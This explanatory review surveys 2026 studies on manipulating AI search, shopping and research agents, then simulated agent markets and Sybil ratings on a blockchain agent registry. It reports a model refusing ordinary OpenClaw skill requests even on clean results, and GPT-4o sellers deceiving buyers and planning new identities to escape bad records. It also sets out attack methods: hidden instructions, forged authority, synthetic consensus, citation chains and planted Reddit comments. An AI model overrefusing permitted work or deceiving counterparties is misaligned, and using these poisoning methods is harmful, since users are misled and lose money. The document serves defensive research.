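An attacker can use a web page to manipulate an assistant in two ways. The first is to include instructions to the model, such as an order to rank a product first, often in text that human readers can't see. Developers train models to refuse such instructions, and software can scan pages for them. The second is generative engine optimization (GEO), which works without instructions by making the page look like evidence, such as a buyer's guide, a clinical study or a forum thread in which several people praise the same product. The model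 then repeats the attacker's claim when it summarizes what it has read.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that authoritative language, citations, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source appears in an assistant's answer. A dishonest shop can invent quotations and statistics, and a filter that looks for commands will not detect them. In March 2026, Chinese state television exposed a trade in fake reviews written to get into assistants' answers.

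### Thirteen models and five kinds of attack

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) compared the two approaches with a test called SearchGEO. The test had 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer software. One was about supplements for type 2 diabetes. For each question, the attacker had an invented product or service to promote. The models searched through a program that returned real Google results, except that the attacker's pages replaced the first result or the first three. Models could search again, and they got results without the attacker's pages if a later query was far enough from the original topic.

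The researchers then used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether each answer recommended the attacker's product. A recommendation counted even if the answer also included advice to consult a professional. When they planted nothing, none of the 13 models recommended any of these products.

The table shows the attack success rates. Hidden text has two rows because the researchers tried it both as an instruction and as a false fact.

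| Attack | What the attacker does | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden instruction** | Orders the model to favor the product, in text people can't see | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| **Hidden false fact** | Presents invented evidence, in text people can't see | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| **Misleading summary** | Praises the product in the search summary but not on the page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
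| **Forged authority** | Makes one page look like the work of an institution or expert | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| **Synthetic consensus** | Publishes three different kinds of page that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| **Citation chain** | Has a review cite a fake authority, and a forum post cite both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Hidden text almost never worked. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden instructions succeeded once in 44 attempts, while false facts hidden in the same way succeeded eight times. The difference therefore came from whether the text read as an order or as evidence.

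Across all six rows, the success rate was lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.0%) and GPT-5.4-mini (0.8%) and highest for Gemini 3 Flash (31.4%). The other models were GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus, MiniMax-M2.7 and two versions of DeepSeek V4. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several of the other developers have since released newer models.

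These overall rates include attacks that a competent fraudster would not use. For the last three attacks, the average rate is about 25% across all 13 models and 55% for Gemini 3 Flash. The subject also mattered. Across all models, the citation chain succeeded on 66% of software questions but only 18% of finance questions.

None of the 264 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded, which is impressive but doesn't prove that the model is immune. Even if the attacks had been independent, a true success rate of about 1% could have produced the same result, and they were not independent because they reused the same 44 questions. A test with a few hundred cases can't establish a rate as low as the 0.01% that made an attack on a million users unprofitable in the earlier example.

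The resistant models resisted the attack in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often noted that the planted results might be coordinated and based its answer on the other results. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average and seems to have relied mostly on what it learned in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched the most, at 4.9 times per question, but still endorsed the attacker's product in 9.1% of cases, so searching more was not enough by itself to prevent endorsements.

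Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted pages, using only Gemini 3 Flash. One page from the synthetic consensus succeeded 39% of the time, two pages 55% and three pages 77%. Repeating a single forged institutional page two or three times made almost no difference. Trusting several different sources more than one repeated source is normally sensible, but here one attacker had planted all the pages.

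An attack can also shift an answer without producing an endorsement. In 15% of the failed citation chains, the answer was still noticeably closer to the attacker's claim than the same model's answer to clean search results.

SearchGEO also gives some idea of how often models fail together under attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash both endorsed the attacker's product in 33 of the 264 attacks, compared with about 14 if their failures had been independent. The correlation between their failures was about 0.39, partly because some attacks, such as hidden text, failed on nearly every model. A second opinion would still have helped at times, even from a model made by the same company, because 23 of the 56 attacks that fooled Gemini 3.1 Pro did not fool Gemini 3.5 Flash.

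### Fake brands inside real reviews

For a June 2026 test called FORGE, described in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen collected ten real web pages about each of 225 products and services, from smartphones to restaurants in Shenzhen. In the first three pages of each set, they replaced the main brand with an invented one and left the rest of the text and the web address unchanged. They then asked 12 models, in Chinese, to recommend five options.

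Gemini 3 Flash recommended the fake brand least often, in 13.3% of cases, and Ministral 3, a small model from the French company Mistral, most often, in 73.8%. The rate was 20.9% for GPT-5.4, 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 49.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have newer models now. When a model recommended the fake brand, it listed that brand first 57% of the time. With the original pages, none of the 275 answers included a fake brand.

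The category mattered about as much as the model. On average, the models recommended the fake in 23% of cases for phones and computers and in 82% for restaurants. To find out why, Luo and Chen asked six of the models to name brands without giving them any pages. The models recommended the fakes less often in categories where they tended to name the same real brands, which suggests that models are harder to fool in markets they know. The categories where they are easiest to fool include local services and restaurants, where people are also likely to need advice.

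In the restaurant results, the same altered pages led each of the 12 models to recommend the fake more than half the time. Switching assistants would probably not help a user avoid such an attack, and an attacker in this market would not need to write separate pages for each assistant.

A single altered page was much less effective. Luo and Chen tested this on 45 digital products with six models whose weights anyone can download. When the altered page was the first search result, the models recommended the fake in 2% to 27% of cases. When it was in second to tenth place, the average was 1% to 4%. An attacker might be able to reach first place, since user-generated content held that position in 52% of the original searches, but a new post would have to outrank every other result.

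Some answers made the fake brand sound better than the altered pages did. When asked about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 claimed that technical forums often recommended the fake brand, although none of the three altered pages contained that claim. A user would probably take this claim as additional evidence that the brand was good.

Reasoning before answering made the two models that Luo and Chen tested easier to fool. Qwen3.5-9B recommended the fake brand in 56.9% of cases with reasoning on and 38.7% with it off. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the rates were 80.4% and 71.6%. The true difference may be smaller, because the rates in the main test, where both models also reasoned, were only 45.8% and 73.3%. Both models are small, so the result may not hold for the large models behind commercial assistants.

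The six downloadable models' reasoning was also typically about six times as long when they noticed and rejected the fake brand as when they recommended it. Brief reasoning may draw a model's attention to the planted name without continuing long enough to expose it as fake. But the link between longer reasoning and rejection is only a correlation, and the models may have reasoned longer about fakes that already looked suspicious.

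### Why the two studies disagree

Four models were in both tests, and their ranking in one was almost the reverse of their ranking in the other. The last column of the table comes from an additional experiment on 75 of the FORGE products, in which Luo and Chen replaced the three pages with entirely invented reviews.

| Model | SearchGEO, all attacks | SearchGEO, synthetic consensus | FORGE, brand swaps | FORGE, invented reviews |
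|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.8% | 24% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 9.1% | 9.1% | 51.6% | 85% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 21.2% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 99% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 31.4% | 72.7% | 13.3% | 56% |

Claude's result depends partly on how the researchers made the pages. Invented reviews fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 about half as often as brand swaps did on the same products, while the other 11 models in FORGE recommended the fake more often. SearchGEO also used invented pages. A brand swap keeps a real reviewer's prose and a real site's address, so the page contains few signs of tampering for a model to detect. Most attackers couldn't edit somebody else's article in this way, although they could imitate one.

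The questions also differed. Many SearchGEO questions have a standard answer, such as an established treatment or a well-known password manager, so a model could give good advice without mentioning the attacker's product. FORGE told the models to give their recommendations directly, with brief reasons, and left room for five. Even within FORGE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the fake in 20% of cases for phones and computers but in every case for restaurants.

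Luo and Chen repeated the test in English with 30 products and services. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended the fake in 47% of cases, so language doesn't explain its result. But language may explain much of the disagreement about Gemini 3 Flash, which both studies found easy to fool in English. In Luo and Chen's tests, it recommended the fake in 60% of English cases and 22% of cases in the matching Chinese categories. These figures are rough because each model was tested on only 30 cases.

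SearchGEO let the models search again, while FORGE did not. Further searches could have helped Claude by returning clean results, but Chen and colleagues estimate that only 36 of its 711 searches returned anything other than the prepared results. Whatever protected Claude therefore worked mostly while the planted pages were still in view.

The studies' results also seem to conflict on whether a page's place in the search results matters. FORGE found that a single altered page had to come first, whereas Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of position. But Chen and colleagues moved three agreeing pages together, and they ran this test only on Gemini 3 Flash. The synthetic consensus succeeded 77% of the time at the top of the results, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. A model might overlook one odd page further down but notice three that agree. With just over 40 cases per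 position, the test could also have missed a moderate effect. Settling the question would require running both designs on the same models.

A company choosing a model for its shopping assistant could therefore read either study and make the wrong choice for its customers. It would need to test the model on the products, language and kinds of page that those customers will encounter.

### Promoting real but unsuitable products

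Most sellers have a real product to promote, though it may not do what the buyer needs. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 600 shopping requests for goods such as baby monitors, air purifiers and office chairs. Each request came with a shortlist of real products and pages about them. The researchers picked products that were not the best match, many of which failed a stated requirement, and rewrote only one page, which the seller controlled.

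For example, a seller's page might claim that the cheapest plan of a meeting-transcription tool includes single sign-on, while the separate pricing page shows it doesn't. The 22 kinds of rewrite included false claims like this one, missing caveats, and sales material presented as an independent guide. Every other page remained truthful.

The models were Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B, Devstral Small 2 24B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. When the seller's page was honest but had the same format, the unsuitable product reached the top three in 3% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. With the eight most realistic rewrites, it did so in an average of 73% to 91% of cases. For Gemma and Qwen, the most effective rewrite was a comparison note that left out the product's weakness. Combining more tricks did not reliably work better.

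These results are worrying because the models often had the contrary evidence available. The product reached the top three 93% of the time when Gemma's answer overlooked its flaw, and still did so 59% of the time when the answer recognized the flaw. One weakness of the study is that GPT-5.5 both wrote the misleading pages and determined which products met the requirements, and people checked its work on only 60 of the 600 cases.

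*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 5 is the newest Claude model in any of these attack studies, though Anthropic has since released newer ones. The attacks tried to move a real hotel, restaurant or tour operator to first place by editing one page that the assistant had already retrieved. An automated attacker revised the page up to 20 times, using the assistant's previous answers as feedback.

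The attacker succeeded in 62 of 124 trials, whereas the same businesses never came first in 160 answers based on the unedited pages. In the part of the study that used all 23 editing techniques, the attacker succeeded in 61% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 26% on Sonnet 5, but the two models read different pages, so these rates are not directly comparable. Plain claims again worked better than instructions. Visible claims put the business first in 10 of 12 trials, and visible instructions did so in 2 of 12.

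Sonnet 5 resisted every first attempt in that part of the study, but the attacker had succeeded in 4% of trials after five attempts and in 26% after 20. Tests with one fixed attack may therefore understate the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. In new sessions, the winning edits still put the business first 94% of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 58% on Sonnet 5. But Caville and colleagues used only four queries, all about travel or dining, so the exact percentages could be quite different for other queries.

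### One comment, many questions

All of these experiments gave the model the attacker's page directly, but on the open web a search has to find it first. Zhang and colleagues studied this step for deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The same pages appeared repeatedly, even though more searching should make any one page less important. One YouTube video turned up for 11 questions comparing the same kinds of product.

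User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages the systems found, and more than half of it came from Reddit. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 recurring user-generated pages in common. A popular Reddit thread can therefore become a single point of failure, because answers to many questions, sometimes from different agents, depend on it. An attacker who adds a comment there doesn't need to predict how a user will phrase a question.

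For each topic, the researchers chose the user-generated page that a system retrieved most often. They added about 13 words to the page's search summary, recommending something that doesn't exist, such as an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin. They made the change inside their own software, so nothing false went online.

| System | Altered page reached the system | Report named the fake |
|---|---|---|
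| **OmniThink** | 57% | 22% |
| **Co-STORM** | 61% | 31% |
| **STORM** | 76% | 37% |

When the altered page reached the systems, 38% to 51% of reports named the fake. In another experiment, the systems read whole Reddit threads instead of summaries, and the researchers added about 130 words to the end of up to three threads per topic. The planted text was at most 4% of what the systems read, but 18% to 31% of all reports named the fake.

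The danger depended heavily on the topic. Many people on Reddit discuss how to cancel a cable subscription, so the same threads kept appearing. Questions about weight-loss supplements produced almost no recurring user-generated pages. But moderators of supplement forums said spammers were already trying such attacks, so the researchers ran a larger test on Co-STORM with 460 questions from people interested in supplements. A nonexistent compound appeared in 10% of the reports.

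All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. Zhang and colleagues couldn't attack commercial systems without publishing false pages, so they only counted the citations in those systems' reports. User-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in those from OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI's system may be less exposed, but an agent can also use a page without citing it.

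### Defenses and what they cost

Telling a model to ignore instructions in web pages is sensible but does little against GEO. When Wen and colleagues tried it on three models, the attack success rate changed by at most three percentage points, and it rose for one of them.

**Skeptical prompts.** Asking models to be more suspicious made attacks less successful in one study and more successful in another. Chen and colleagues told three models to scrutinize sources, look for independent confirmation and watch for manipulation. The attack success rate fell from 31% to 25% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20% to 13% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17% to 6% on MiniMax-M2.7. Luo and Chen told their models to distrust unfamiliar brands that lacked support from several independent sources, and the average success rate rose from 43% to 53%. It rose from 13% to 44% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 40% to 84% on Gemini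 3.1 Pro.

Luo and Chen suspect that their prompt made the models focus on a name they would otherwise have ignored. Another, simpler reason may be that the prompt included a request for confirmation from several sources, which the three altered pages appeared to provide.

The software around a model can also change the result. Chen and colleagues ran the same three models with the default setup of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The success rate of forged authority rose from 27% to 59% on Gemini 3 Flash but fell on the other two. An operator that changes its assistant's setup would need to repeat its security tests.

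Wen and colleagues tried five defenses. The most effective one made the model list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking the products. It reduced how often the unsuitable product reached the top three from 80% to 50% of cases on Gemma, from 78% to 39% on Qwen and from 91% to 73% on Devstral. The overall quality of the rankings improved on Gemma and Qwen and fell slightly on Devstral. The attack still worked several times as often as an honest page did.

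Asking only for reasons and citations was a poor substitute. It made Qwen and Devstral slightly easier to fool. It reduced the attack's success on Gemma, but the share of answers with a best-matching product in the top three also fell, from 68% to 50%. A model can still cite a source for a bad choice if the seller's page supplies one.

**Agreement filters.** A filter can remove dubious recommendations after the model has answered. Luo and Chen tried deleting any brand that appeared on fewer than four of the ten pages. This caught the fake brand 90% of the time but also deleted 63% of the genuine recommendations, which would leave a user who asked for five good options with about two. The filter worked only because the attacker had altered three pages, one fewer than the threshold. With a threshold of three, it caught almost no fakes and still deleted about half of the genuine brands. An attacker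 who learned that the threshold was four could get past the filter by publishing one more page.

Luo and Chen also tried keeping only brands that the model would name without reading anything. This filter removed the fake brand in about 95% of cases, but also removed 68% of genuine recommendations. It would also exclude any company too new to appear in the training data.

**Credibility re-ranking.** A gentler approach than deleting pages is to show the model the more credible ones first. Luo and Chen put professional media and brands' own sites at the top, shops next and user-generated content last. On six models, this lowered the rate from 50% to 42%. The researchers had altered whichever pages came first in the search, including some professional ones, so re-ranking sometimes moved a fake up. It might work better in practice against attackers who can post only on forums, but a fraudster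 who gets onto a favored site would benefit from the ranking.

**Blocking or screening user-generated content.** Zhang and colleagues removed eight large sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, from Co-STORM's searches, which stops comments on those sites from reaching the system. An automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though they caution that the score is not very sensitive to the kinds of sources a report uses. Blocking these sites can remove useful information. Someone trying to cancel a subscription, for example, may learn more from other customers than from the company's help page. Attackers can also still post on smaller, unblocked forums.

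Screening each text for signs of manipulation would keep the useful comments, but the planted text was more fluent than the real comments, so a filter that removes awkward writing would discard real comments and keep the planted text. Having a language model inspect every retrieved page would increase model calls by 33% to 61%, and the researchers did not measure how much planted text it would catch.

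Asking the advisor to check its own answer may not help much either. On the software questions, Chen and colleagues had each model rate the credibility of its answers that endorsed the attacker's product, and the average rating was 0.61 out of 1. GPT-5.4-mini, which saw only the question and the answer, gave the same answers 0.30. A separate model that has not read the planted pages might therefore be a more useful check, although the experiment measured how credible the answers looked, not whether users would have received better advice.

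**Overrejection.** An advisor can also become safer by refusing to trust anything unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues saw this when they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend "skills," add-ons for AI agents such as OpenClaw. The models endorse a skill by giving a command to install it, so a mistake could do harm immediately.

Three fake pages promoting a nonexistent skill persuaded GPT-5.4-mini in all ten OpenClaw scenarios. In a comparison of three agent systems, it accepted the fake in 17 of 18 cases, and the larger GPT-5.5 did so in 16. In the main test, GPT-5.4-mini had endorsed only 0.8% of the fakes. If it relied there on what it learned in training, this may have protected it on diabetes supplements but not on software too new to appear in its training data.

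Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the fake skills. But even when the search results were clean, it gave no useful answer in any of the ten OpenClaw scenarios, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw itself or its skills. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well. The researchers then changed four scenarios to lower-risk tasks, such as reporting flight prices instead of booking flights. Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw but still gave no useful answer in three of the four. Its attack success rate was zero throughout, so counting only successful attacks would not have revealed the problem.

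## Simulated markets and a live registry where AI agents judge counterparts

When an assistant recommends a bad shop, the user can still notice before paying. An AI agent that shops for the user can remove that chance, because it chooses the counterpart and sends the money itself. The counterpart may also be an AI agent that can answer questions, make offers and lie. Few such markets exist yet, so researchers have built simulated ones. A public registry of AI agents has also been live since January 2026, and anyone can see there what happens to ratings when posting one costs almost nothing.

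### Buying tacos in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market that Microsoft built to study such dealings. AI agents represent both the customers and the businesses, which are fictional Mexican restaurants and building contractors. If a customer wants a particular dish at a restaurant with live music, for example, the customer's agent searches for restaurants, messages them, receives offers and pays for one.

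The agent's score is the value of the purchase to the customer minus the price. Bansal and colleagues set the value at twice the average price of the items, and at zero if anything the customer asked for is missing. If the dish normally costs $11, an agent that buys it for $9 scores $13. If the restaurant has no live music, the score is −$9.

The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, all of which have released newer models since October 2025. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total score when given a list of the three best-matching businesses. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results did not help. In the larger restaurant market, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced the customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65%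 with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. They count six strategies, including an honest description used for comparison. The other five are fake credentials (such as awards the business never won), social proof (invented reviews and customer numbers), scare stories about competitors, and two kinds of instruction to the customer's agent. The weaker instruction was to choose the business, and the stronger one used a made-up emergency involving the business's rivals.

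| Model | Response to manipulation |
|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | Resisted practically everything |
| **GPT-4.1** | Mostly resisted |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | Mostly resisted, but the stronger instruction had some effect in the restaurant market |
| **GPT-4o** | Instructions often captured every payment, and ordinary persuasion worked too |
| **GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B** | As for GPT-4o, with fake credentials and social proof especially effective |
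| **Qwen3-14B** | Completed too few purchases to judge |

Differences between the tasks may explain why the better models resisted fake credentials here, while invented evidence fooled many newer models in the attacks on web search. A customer who wants a certain dish and live music gives the agent something definite to check, and a fake award doesn't change whether a restaurant offers them. None of the five strategies involved lying about the requested items or amenities, where a dishonest seller would have the most to gain.

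### The advantage of answering first

Even without any deception, all the models strongly favored the first offer to arrive. Depending on the model and market, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues reported that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market it was only 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%). Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted manipulation, took the first offer every time in some conditions.

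The order of the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, wherever it appeared in the list. But Qwen3-4B chose the last of the three 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

Taking the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but a fraudster can easily exploit the habit with software that replies within a second. A filter for false claims would not catch this, because a fast reply is not a false claim. Switching to another company's model would not help either, since the models shared the habit. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the habit also explains part of the harm from long lists, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first. An operator could try collecting offers for a fixed time and showing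 them to the agent in random order. The agent might still prefer the first offer it saw, but sellers could not get that position by replying faster.

The agents in this market did not rate one another or learn from earlier purchases, so the experiment can't show whether a reputation system would have kept the businesses honest.

### Sellers who stake money on their claims

Lei and colleagues added ratings and repeated sales in TruthMarketTwin, the simulation in which they tested warrants, the deposits that a buyer can claim if a product is not as advertised. Ten sellers and ten buyers trade for ten rounds. All of them run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Each seller decides what quality to make and what quality to advertise, and buyers discover the true quality only after paying. The seller's profit on each sale is

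profit = P(advertised quality) − C(true quality) − δ × E(advertised quality)

P is the price, C is the cost of production and E is the deposit. The symbol δ equals 1 if a buyer successfully challenges a warrant and 0 otherwise.

A high-quality product costs $4 to make and sells for $8, while a low-quality one costs $2 and sells for $3. The deposit on a claim of high quality is $8. An honest sale of a high-quality product earns the seller 8 − 4 = $4. Selling a low-quality product as high quality earns 8 − 2 = $6, but if the seller offered a warrant and the buyer challenges it, the seller loses $2 (8 − 2 − 8 = −2). Buyers value the two qualities at $12 and $4, and a challenge costs them $1.

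| Product advertised as high quality | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest sale** | $4 | $4 |
| **Deceptive sale, no successful challenge** | $6 | −$4 |
| **Deceptive sale, successful challenge** | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a share p of deceptive sales under warrant, each deceptive sale earns the seller an average of 6 − 8p dollars. Lying therefore earns less than honesty once buyers challenge more than a quarter of these sales. A cheated buyer has good reason to challenge, since a $1 challenge recovers $8.

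Lei and colleagues ran the market five times with ratings alone and five times with ratings and optional warrants. The table shows the averages per run.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | 357 | 462 |
| **Deceptive sales** | 46 (13%) | 14 (3%) |
| **Sellers' total profit** | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| **Buyers' total gain** | $776 | $1,485 |

Warrants made both sides better off, and Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers in which warrants also reduced cheating. But the sellers may have changed their behavior because their instructions explained the penalty in detail, rather than because they lost any deposits. The 14 remaining deceptive sales brought in $84, or exactly $6 each, so the totals show no forfeited deposits. Either the sellers lied only about products without a warrant, or buyers did not challenge the lies.

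The test also gave ratings no chance to affect sales, because buyers had more money than they needed and bought every product on offer, whatever the seller's record. On eBay, sales shrank after a seller's first negative rating. A seller in the simulation could earn $54 a round by passing off nine cheap products as good ones, compared with $16 from four honest high-quality sales. GPT-4o had instructions to maximize profit, yet only 13% of its sales were deceptive. Buyers also had reason to keep buying, since they gained an average of $2.60 on each product advertised as high quality, even though about 17% of these were fake.

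That level of honesty did not hold in another set of runs with ratings alone, where sellers misrepresented 26% of the products they listed. The researchers also interviewed sellers during those runs, asking them to choose between an honest and a dishonest plan. When asked to imagine that the market was about to close, every seller chose to switch to low quality, much as some eBay sellers seem to have cheated before leaving. In 63% of interviews, sellers said they would escape a bad record by returning under a new identity, and they did this about 11 times per run. The interview answers are weaker evidence than the actions because some questions suggested the dishonest plan, and the one about new identities told sellers that they had already committed fraud.

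Lei and colleagues also sent sellers messages about rising fees, debts or a price war. With warrants in place, deceptive sales fell to zero under the fee message and averaged one per run under the debt message. Under the price-war message, they averaged 8 per run with warrants and about 10 without, but that difference is too small to mean much over five runs. The platform fixed all prices, so the "price war" could not reduce anyone's profit. Sellers in these tests could also talk to one another, which may be why they cheated less than in the main experiment even without warrants.

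In TruthMarketTwin, the buyer always learns the true quality and always wins a justified challenge. Outside a simulation, a seller might claim to have sent shoes that never arrived. Somebody has to hold the deposits and settle such disputes, and everyone in the market would depend on them. The deposits also tie up $8 for every $8 sale, which is harder for a poor newcomer than for an established firm.

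### A registry that anyone can write to

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing and rating AI agents on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly so that no single company controls it. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on January 29, 2026, and a few days later on BNB Smart Chain and Base, where fees are lower. One part gives each agent a lasting identity, and another stores ratings. A third part, for independent checks of an agent's work, was not yet in use by mid-May.

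Suppose an agent needs to buy data from a service it has never used. It can look up the service's ratings, each a number with up to two labels that the reviewer chooses, such as "quality" or "uptime." Anyone except the rated agent's owner or operator may post a rating, and reviewers don't have to show that they were customers. There is no official score, so whoever reads the ratings decides which reviewers to count, and the registry returns the average of those reviewers' ratings. According to the standard, counting everybody invites Sybil attacks, but it leaves identifying good reviewers to other services.

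Ratings were scarce at first. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) counted 980 ratings from 197 addresses, and no reviewer had withdrawn one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) then collected every registration and rating on all three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registered agents** | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
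| **Agents with a valid file and a declared service** | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| **Ratings** | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| **Reviewers** | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| **Reviewers flagged as Sybils** | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| **Ratings from flagged reviewers** | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| **Median cost of posting a rating** | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| **Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers** | 247 (15.8%) | 3,356 (77.9%) | 24,822 (86.8%) |

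Even honest ratings would be hard to use, because reviewers do not share a scale. On Ethereum, some ratings labeled "review" were out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 730 ratings were amounts of revenue. The registry accepts almost any number, so a single extreme rating could reduce the most-rated agent's average, 99.9 across 1,552 ratings, to zero. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, Xiong and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between an agent's two scores. If the scores measured an agent's quality, they should agree more closely.

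Capping each rating at 100 would stop the extreme ones but leave the averages easy to move. Among ratings that seemed to use a 100-point scale, one additional perfect score, which would cost about a quarter of a cent on Base, was enough to lift the median agent's average above 90.

### How the researchers identified Sybil reviewers

A new blockchain account normally needs currency to pay its first fee, so somebody has to send it some. Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer, then who first funded that funder, and so on to the start of the funding chain. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same account, even if the reviewers were on different blockchains.

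This method can flag innocent people. Customers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange may share a first funder without knowing one another, and Xiong and colleagues describe no step that removes exchanges. A company that honestly tests thousands of agents from several accounts would also look like a Sybil attacker. The flagged shares are best read as the proportion of reviewers with a suspicious link, some of whom may be genuine.

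Some groups' behavior is harder to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain, and most of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a perfect score, and 79 of those accounts did nothing afterwards. The operator funded them through a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain). The flagging rule ignores such funding, so the method also misses some coordinated reviewers.

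Proof of payment would help only if somebody checked it, and the registry does not. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or completed task. On Base, the few ratings that claimed a payment were just as likely to come from flagged reviewers as the rest (92.6% in both cases).

Xiong and colleagues recommend that it should. They also suggest fixed rating scales, a limit on the influence of accounts that share a funder, and a median instead of an average. A median resists a few extreme ratings, but it would not have helped on BNB Smart Chain or Base, where flagged reviewers wrote more than 90% of the ratings. Even verified payments would not stop all fake ratings, because one person can own both the buyer and the seller and get the money back. Amazon sellers similarly refunded the customers who wrote their fake reviews.

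### Did the flagged ratings mislead anyone?

Nobody has shown that the ratings led buyers to choose worse agents or lose money. Xiong and colleagues did not study this, and it is unclear how many buyers read the ratings.

Many of the ratings could hardly have misled a customer. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a registration file, so a buyer would have found no description and no service to hire. The flagged reviewers on Base rated agents of every kind, which looks more like automated filling of the registry than promotion of particular sellers.

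Ethereum gives more reason for concern. Among agents there with a valid file and a declared service, 81% had ratings from flagged reviewers. When these agents also had other ratings, the flagged ones typically raised their scores by about 16 points. This is consistent with sellers promoting services that people can actually buy, although some of the flagged reviewers may have been satisfied customers. For agents on BNB Smart Chain with both flagged and other ratings, the flagged ones typically lowered scores by about 9 points.

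Attackers also had little to steal. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70 in total and the mean was $16.74. Xiong and colleagues point out that $0.70 is 259 times the cost of a false rating. But an attack also has to bring in customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and $0.70 is too little to attract many criminals. The traced payments exclude money that passed through shared accounts, so the real sums were probably larger.

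Sellers will have more to gain from manipulating the registry's averages if the market grows. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026. If an advisor took the registry's averages at face value, a seller could then spend a few cents to reach everyone who relies on that advisor.

### Capping how much a rating can put at risk

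AgentValve is a proposal to limit fraud losses without first working out which identities are fake. Each agent trusts certain others up to a fixed sum, and a payment goes through only if trust links with enough capacity connect the buyer to the seller. For example, if a buyer's agent trusts a broker with $10 and the broker trusts a seller with $10, the buyer's agent can pay the seller up to $10.

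The payment takes up room on every link along the way until the buyer reports back. A good report frees that room and gives the buyer a direct link to the seller, worth as much as the payment. A bad report destroys the room. If the buyer doesn't report before a deadline, the room becomes available again.

AgentValve limits the money at risk by using the maximum-flow idea behind some Sybil-resistant scoring rules. If honest agents trust a fraudster's accounts with a total of $20, those agents can have at most $20 at risk at any moment, however many fake accounts the fraudster adds.

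Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype with up to 10,000 fake identities. Under two simple policies that counted everyone's positive reports, the amount at risk rose in proportion to the number of fakes, while under AgentValve it did not rise. The mathematics guarantees this result, so the test mainly confirms that the software follows the design.

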